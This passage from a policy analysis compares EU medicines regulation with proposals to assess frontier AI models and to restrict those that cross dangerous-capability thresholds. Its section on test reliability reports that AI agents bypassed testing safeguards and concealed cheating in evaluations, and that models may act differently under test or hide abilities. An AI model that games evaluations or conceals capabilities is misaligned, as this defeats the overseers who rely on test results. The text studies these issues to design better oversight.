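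The independence of the AI Office is more doubtful. Novelli and colleagues note that, besides enforcing the Act, the Office must under its founding decision help spread the benefits of AI and support the swift development of trustworthy systems that make the EU more competitive. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, also negotiates trade and security with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

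Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission cannot set the political agenda, write digital laws, enforce them and evaluate them without one role affecting another. They point out that EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent but has no equivalent requirement for the Commission as an enforcer. That slightly overstates the difference, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But the treaties do not separate the officials who investigate a company from the commissioners who may want a trade deal with its government.

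The evidence of political pressure comes from other digital laws, mainly the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed its decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Bertuzzi (2026) cites press reports that the trade commissioner lobbied to delay a sanction against Google. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters found that formal DMA enforcement decisions fell by 37% after President Trump's inauguration, although overall enforcement activity rose by 18%.

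A fall in decisions may partly reflect which cases happened to be ready. The Commission also does not always give way. Euronews has also reported that it fined Google €890 million despite looming American tariffs. Bruegel concedes that by March 2026 there was no evidence that the Commission had enforced the three digital laws wrongly, but adds that such evidence is hard to find because outsiders rarely have the information to show that the Commission should have opened a case. This difficulty applies fully to designations, which outsiders can trigger only by persuading the Commission.

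Bruegel uses a simple game to show why trade threats might work. The EU gains a benefit B from enforcing its rules against an American company, but a trade war would cost it D, which is larger than B. Tariffs hurt the United States too, so a government that weighed only its own losses would not impose them, and the EU could safely enforce. But if Washington can commit to retaliating anyway, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss of D − B, and the Commission is better off not enforcing. A regulator that cares only about applying the law would enforce regardless. The EU would still suffer the trade war, so the regulator's independence would help only if it persuaded Washington that threats were pointless.

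Research on other regulators moderately supports independence. Bruegel cites a comparison of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, in which the formally independent ones had a better reputation for enforcement. Another study found that this benefit disappeared when independence was only formal and the government kept some control. The panel's formal guarantees may therefore matter less than the Commission's control over its staff and information.

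### Should a separate agency take over?

Novelli and colleagues consider turning the AI Office into a decentralised agency like EMA. They say it would be freer of the Commission's political agenda and could issue binding decisions. EMA itself lacks that power over medicines. The main risks they see are that the agency would become isolated from other EU bodies or pursue its own aims. They expect a hybrid of a Commission department and one or more agencies to work best.

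The researchers also propose avoiding duplication by merging the scientific panel with the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society groups are represented. They themselves call the forum "an institutionalised form of lobbying". The merger would take the AI procedure further from the medicines model, because EMA keeps industry employees out of its assessments and a merged body would have trouble doing so.

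Commentators who agree that the Commission is too political still disagree about whether an independent agency should enforce AI rules. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. In its 2026 paper, Bruegel recommended an agency only for the DSA. It said one might not yet suit the AI Act because of legal hurdles and because the Commission would lose expertise it needs while the rules are still changing. Zenner and Koomen would include general-purpose models. They propose a forum of existing regulators first, then an enforcement agency built out of an existing EU body during the 2028–2034 budget, and full independence after a treaty change. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, also favours a stronger EU-level body, partly because it would serve Europe's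 technological sovereignty. Bruegel fears that a wish to depend less on foreign technology might lead to unfair enforcement against foreign firms, so that goal could undermine the agency's impartiality.

The legal obstacle is the *Meroni* doctrine, which affects the two ways into the class differently. An agency could probably apply the compute threshold, since checking a number leaves it little discretion. Designation would require the agency to weigh the criteria itself, which is much closer to the policy judgement that the Court reserved for the institutions. Zenner and Koomen expect resistance to any transfer of enforcement, because the Commission welcomes new powers for itself but opposes giving them to independent bodies, and member states are reluctant to pay for new bodies.

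## Could a decision that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold be made in the same way?

Several governments, researchers and AI companies want controls that go further than the AI Act's systemic-risk class. Some propose that a public authority approve the most capable models before anyone uses them, as with medicines. Others propose an international body that would act when a model crosses a capability threshold, the point at which it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Under both proposals, somebody must turn test results into a binding decision about a particular model, as the CHMP and the Commission do with clinical trial results.

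### Proposals to approve AI before use

An early and detailed plan, *Certified Safe* (2024), starts from the history of American drug law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

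The proposed procedure follows American aviation law, under which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would first need a training authorisation. The application would describe the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and, if they were satisfactory, set the conditions for using the model. The regulator would therefore decide twice, before training and before release, whereas the CHMP fully assesses a medicine once, usually after its main trials.

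*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why AI would suit such a scheme. Developers build their models in much the same sequence of steps, and only a few can afford to build the largest ones. Approval would also give the government information that only the developer has, and security checks throughout development would make a model harder to steal.

Companies that would have to apply for approval have since made similar proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI called for a US government centre to test the most powerful models before release, and for independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposals, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026),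 the government could block models that failed independent tests, evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder points out that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

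The US government has moved towards testing AI models but not towards requiring approval for their release. In May 2026 the White House was discussing a review of models before release, and an early draft would have made it mandatory. The order that President Trump signed in June only asks companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in the previous draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order explicitly does not authorise licensing, and a classified benchmark is used to determine which models qualify. In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports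 that the administration finalised its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden administration and also advises Anthropic, asked Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). The audits would check whether the claims were true, but developers would not need permission to release their models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider this kind of regulation too weak and have proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

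### Are the tests good enough?

Approval depends on tests, and there are no settled tests for AI. *Certified Safe* concedes that a regulator would have to write specific, testable and complete requirements, and that somebody would have to design reliable experiments for each. In a drug trial, assessors can compare deaths or relapses in two groups of patients, and they have decades of practice in interpreting the results. Nobody has comparable experience with tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

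Medicines regulation also began before the tests were settled. The 1938 US law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug and no power to check whether drugs worked. Trial standards developed partly because the law kept requiring more evidence. EMA and the FDA now reach the same decision on most medicines, but they agree much less often when they have only preliminary data. Most evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is probably more like those preliminary data than the results of a finished trial.

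Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold also requires less evidence than approving it. A regulator can approve a model only with evidence that it is safe enough in all the ways people will use it, whereas one convincing demonstration may be enough to establish a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network during a supervised test, assessors can restrict it without agreeing on an overall measure of safety. Showing that a model lacks the capability is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The lack of settled tests is therefore a better argument against certifying models as safe than against restricting those that have already shown a dangerous capability.

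A more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. A drug's effect on the liver does not depend on whether the patient is in a trial, but a model can respond to signs of a test in its instructions or surroundings. After the attack on Hugging Face, a UN-backed scientific panel reported that OpenAI's agents had bypassed testing safeguards and concealed attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. According to dpa-AFX, the panel doubted whether today's safeguards would work once agents could understand and plan around them. Concealed cheating differs from deliberately performing badly to appear harmless, but it still gives assessors a reason to distrust a reassuring result.

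Assessors can reduce this problem by looking at more than test scores. Evaluators inside a company could examine training records, watch how staff use the model and study its internal workings. Assessors can also treat a failure to find a dangerous capability as provisional and keep monitoring the model, as EMA monitors medicines for rare side effects that no trial could have detected.

These measures may become less effective as models improve. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If a model could reliably hide an ability, extra layers of review would add little, because every assessor would see the same misleading results. EMA and the FDA both accepted olaratumab on early evidence that a larger trial later failed to confirm.

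### Few developers, who hold the evidence

EMA receives applications from many companies, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* counts this as an advantage, because a fairly small regulator could follow every model. But those companies would pay for much of the relevant research and employ many of the people who understand it. EMA has the same problem with experts on rare diseases.

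Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that the largest developers will write the rules to suit themselves. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he called it a "red flag" that Amodei had asked the US government to loosen competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Gomez's company competes with Anthropic, but the danger he describes is real. It is a reason to keep companies out of setting thresholds and assessing models, just as EMA excludes people who work for pharmaceutical companies.

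A government could also use an approval process against a company it disliked. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that even the voluntary American review might lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has challenged it in court.

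The small number of AI developers strengthens the case for separating assessment from decision, because a single office that both assessed and approved models would have great leverage over each developer. Separation limits that leverage if the decider has to justify any departure from the assessors' advice.

AI developers also hold most of the evidence, as medicine developers do, but a medicine without enough evidence does not get an authorisation. An AI developer that never tests for a dangerous capability has nothing to report and can usually still sell its model. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warn that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

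Reporting alone is therefore a weak basis for a threshold decision, especially if developers face restrictions when they report a danger. Developers would need a legal duty to test for specified capabilities, and national institutes would need access to test the models. Audits and protected whistleblowers could expose a developer that had hidden its results.

### Harm before release

Before a medicine goes on sale, the main risk falls on people who have agreed to join a trial that a national authority has approved. An AI model can harm outsiders even before its release. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, so a decision made at release would have come too late to prevent it.

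*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside companies as the first challenge for approval, and proposes controls that start before training. Amodei would likewise require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. The better comparison from medicines is therefore permission to start a clinical trial, not the later marketing authorisation. A threshold decision would have to cover what a developer does with a model internally as well as whether it sells the model. The EU would probably have to clarify the AI Act's exclusion of development work before it could rely on such a rule in court.

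Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses a model internally. *Certified Safe* recommends better ways to track and detect the use of computing power, and protection for whistleblowers. It also stresses security, because a regulator cannot easily undo the theft of a model. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous drug. Nobody could recover a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in this way once thieves had copied them to many computers.

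### Calls for an international body

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the best-known proposal on 21 September 2026, as governments gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the President of the European Commission. Some news reports mistook the 22 signatories for 22 countries. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the statement remained open to new signatories.

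The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states would not let the institution decide for them. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement does not define the thresholds, create an agency or make testing compulsory worldwide. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

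Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board of governors can report a state to the UN Security Council. This process is also layered, because the inspectors do not make the final decision.

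Canada has proposed a different approach, a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December he called the board urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). If it had only the powers of the Financial Stability Board, it would resemble EMA without the Commission. It could publish an expert opinion on an AI model, but governments would decide whether to act on it.

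The main obstacle is the United States, where several leading developers are based. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Later in the autumn, the United States declined to support a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. A White House official called the plan vague and was concerned about bureaucracy, according to a Politico Europe report relayed by UA.News (*US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, 2026).

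In the "Paris call", six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to measures such as some independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards first, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

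The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch considers the search for a global agreement a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiating one would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against them. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him proposing prison sentences for company heads and fines in the billions. The EU's experience with medicines supports his point about time, since it needed more than three and a half years to reform a procedure that already worked. But a national prosecution comes after an attack, and other governments would not learn from it whether the next model could carry one out. Governments could negotiate an agreement and enforce existing laws at the same time, provided they did not use the negotiations as an excuse to delay enforcement.

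### A dangerous capability on the medicines timetable

Suppose a developer tells its government that a new model can break into industrial control systems without human help. Two national institutes test the model, much as the rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's teams assess a medicine. An international panel of scientists then gives an opinion, and a body of government representatives makes a binding decision.

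On the EU's timetable for medicines, the institutes would deliver their first reports after about 80 days, in late March. The panel would send the developer its questions on 1 May and adopt its opinion on day 210, 30 July. The governments would then have 67 days, so the decision would come on 5 October, 277 days after the report. This assumes the developer answers every question immediately. With pauses as long as the average for medicines in 2025, the procedure would take 421 days and end in late February 2028.

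AI would have changed considerably by then. METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length was doubling about every four months. Anthropic gave roughly the same figure a month later in *When AI builds itself*.

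If the length doubles every four months (about 122 days), it doubles almost 2.3 times in 277 days, which makes it about 4.8 times as long. If the best models could complete ten-hour tasks when the developer made its report, their successors could complete tasks of about 48 hours when the governments decided. Over 14 months, the length would grow about 11-fold.

| Timetable | Days | Growth in task length |
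|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US review | up to 30 | 1.2-fold |
| Waiting period that Amodei suggests | 60 to 90 | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from first data to authorisation | 76 | 1.5-fold |
| Average accelerated medicine, 2025 | 209 | 3.3-fold |
| EU time limits for an ordinary medicine, without pauses | 277 | 4.8-fold |
| Average medicine, 2025, with pauses | 421 | 11-fold |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In 277 days, the length would grow about eight-fold if the doubling time were three months, and about 2.5-fold if it were seven. According to IBTimes UK, Britain's institute says it remains "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. Nobody can therefore be sure that the trend has continued.

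Task length also does not measure danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related work, so a model could get much better at them without getting better at designing a pathogen. It could also become dangerous without completing longer tasks, for instance if it learned to find a particular software flaw in minutes.

The figures describe the most advanced models on the market or in development, not the one under assessment. That model may change little in the meantime, although its developer can improve it with further training or better tools. A finding that it could attack industrial systems would therefore still be useful after nine months. But the governments would be deciding about one model when the developer, and probably its competitors, had more capable ones. Unless the finding also covered successors with at least the same capability, the institutes would have to start a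 new assessment for each one.

The developer's incentives would lengthen the delay. If the developer could keep using its model until the governments decided, it would benefit from every pause, unlike a company waiting to sell a medicine.

### Rules for a layered decision

Restrictions should therefore apply as soon as the developer reports the capability or one institute finds credible evidence of it. A new medicine likewise stays off the market while the experts deliberate, but Translarna, which was already authorised, remained on sale for 18 months after the CHMP first advised against it. In urgent cases, EU law allows member states to suspend a medicine themselves, as some did with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

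An emergency restriction on a model should be narrow, such as cutting off its access to outside networks, and should apply to use inside the company. It should lapse unless the authority renews it, much as ESMA must review its emergency measures at least every three months. Even a narrow restriction would discourage some developers from reporting a capability, so the penalty for concealing one would have to be harsher than the restriction.

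Two institutes should then assess the model separately, each with its own testers and full access. EMA's rules allow a co-rapporteur to critique the first report instead of doing a full assessment. Doing the same for AI would take fewer resources but be a weaker check. Disagreements between EMA and the FDA over early support for medicines suggest that a second full assessment is most useful when the evidence is thin.

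The institutes should not see each other's conclusions until both have finished. If both only reread the developer's tests, they could repeat the same mistake, so each should design some of its own. At least one should be outside the developer's home country, whose government might want to protect or punish the company. Both should also exclude people who work for rival developers, since the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus over a conflict of interest.

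The panel should publish its opinion with any dissents. Governments see the CHMP's dissents before they vote, but the public sees them only after the Commission's decision. For an AI model, the panel could publish its vote and the main arguments on both sides within days. It would have to leave out instructions for an attack, just as EMA removes commercially confidential information from its reports. Dissents would also show governments whether the panel disagreed about the test results or about how much danger to accept. Governments have a better claim than the panel to settle the second question.

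If the governments depart from the panel's opinion, they should have to explain why in writing, as the Commission must for medicines. Unlike the EU's rules on AI alerts, the procedure should also require reasons for doing nothing, because inaction would be the easiest way to protect a favoured company.

The governments should be able to send an opinion back once, with a specific question and a deadline. The new safety information about Leqembi was a sensible reason to ask again, whereas the repeated reviews of Translarna kept it on sale longer without changing the opinion.

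The procedure also needs a rule for deadlock. When governments deadlocked over Leqembi, the Commission could settle the matter because it was free to adopt its draft, but Orphacol was left without a decision after governments blocked its refusal. If governments cannot agree about an AI model, the panel's opinion should take effect on a fixed date unless a qualified majority votes against it. Governments that objected would then have to assemble that majority, and could not block the opinion by abstaining.

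A deadlock within the panel is harder to handle. Under the CHMP's rule, a proposal fails without an absolute majority, so the restrictions on an AI model would end even if almost half the panel considered it dangerous. If the restrictions continued instead, a minority could block a model indefinitely. A compromise would be to extend the restrictions once, for perhaps 60 days, while the institutes ran tests the panel had specified. They would then end unless a majority voted to keep them.

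With these rules, the example could run much faster. The institutes might report by day 30, the panel give its opinion by day 45 and the governments decide by day 60, 2 March 2027. At the assumed rate, task length would grow about 1.4-fold in that time. These durations are illustrative, but rolling review gave regulators a head start that made a similar pace possible for the first COVID-19 vaccine. Evaluators working inside AI companies could give the institutes the same head start. Without it, they might have to rush their two reports to meet a 60-day deadline.

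The last step depends on who has power over the developer. A Commission decision on a medicine takes effect throughout the EU, but an international body could enforce its decision only through governments. If the developer were in California and the United States had not joined, other countries could keep the model out of their markets but could not stop the company from using it on its own computers.
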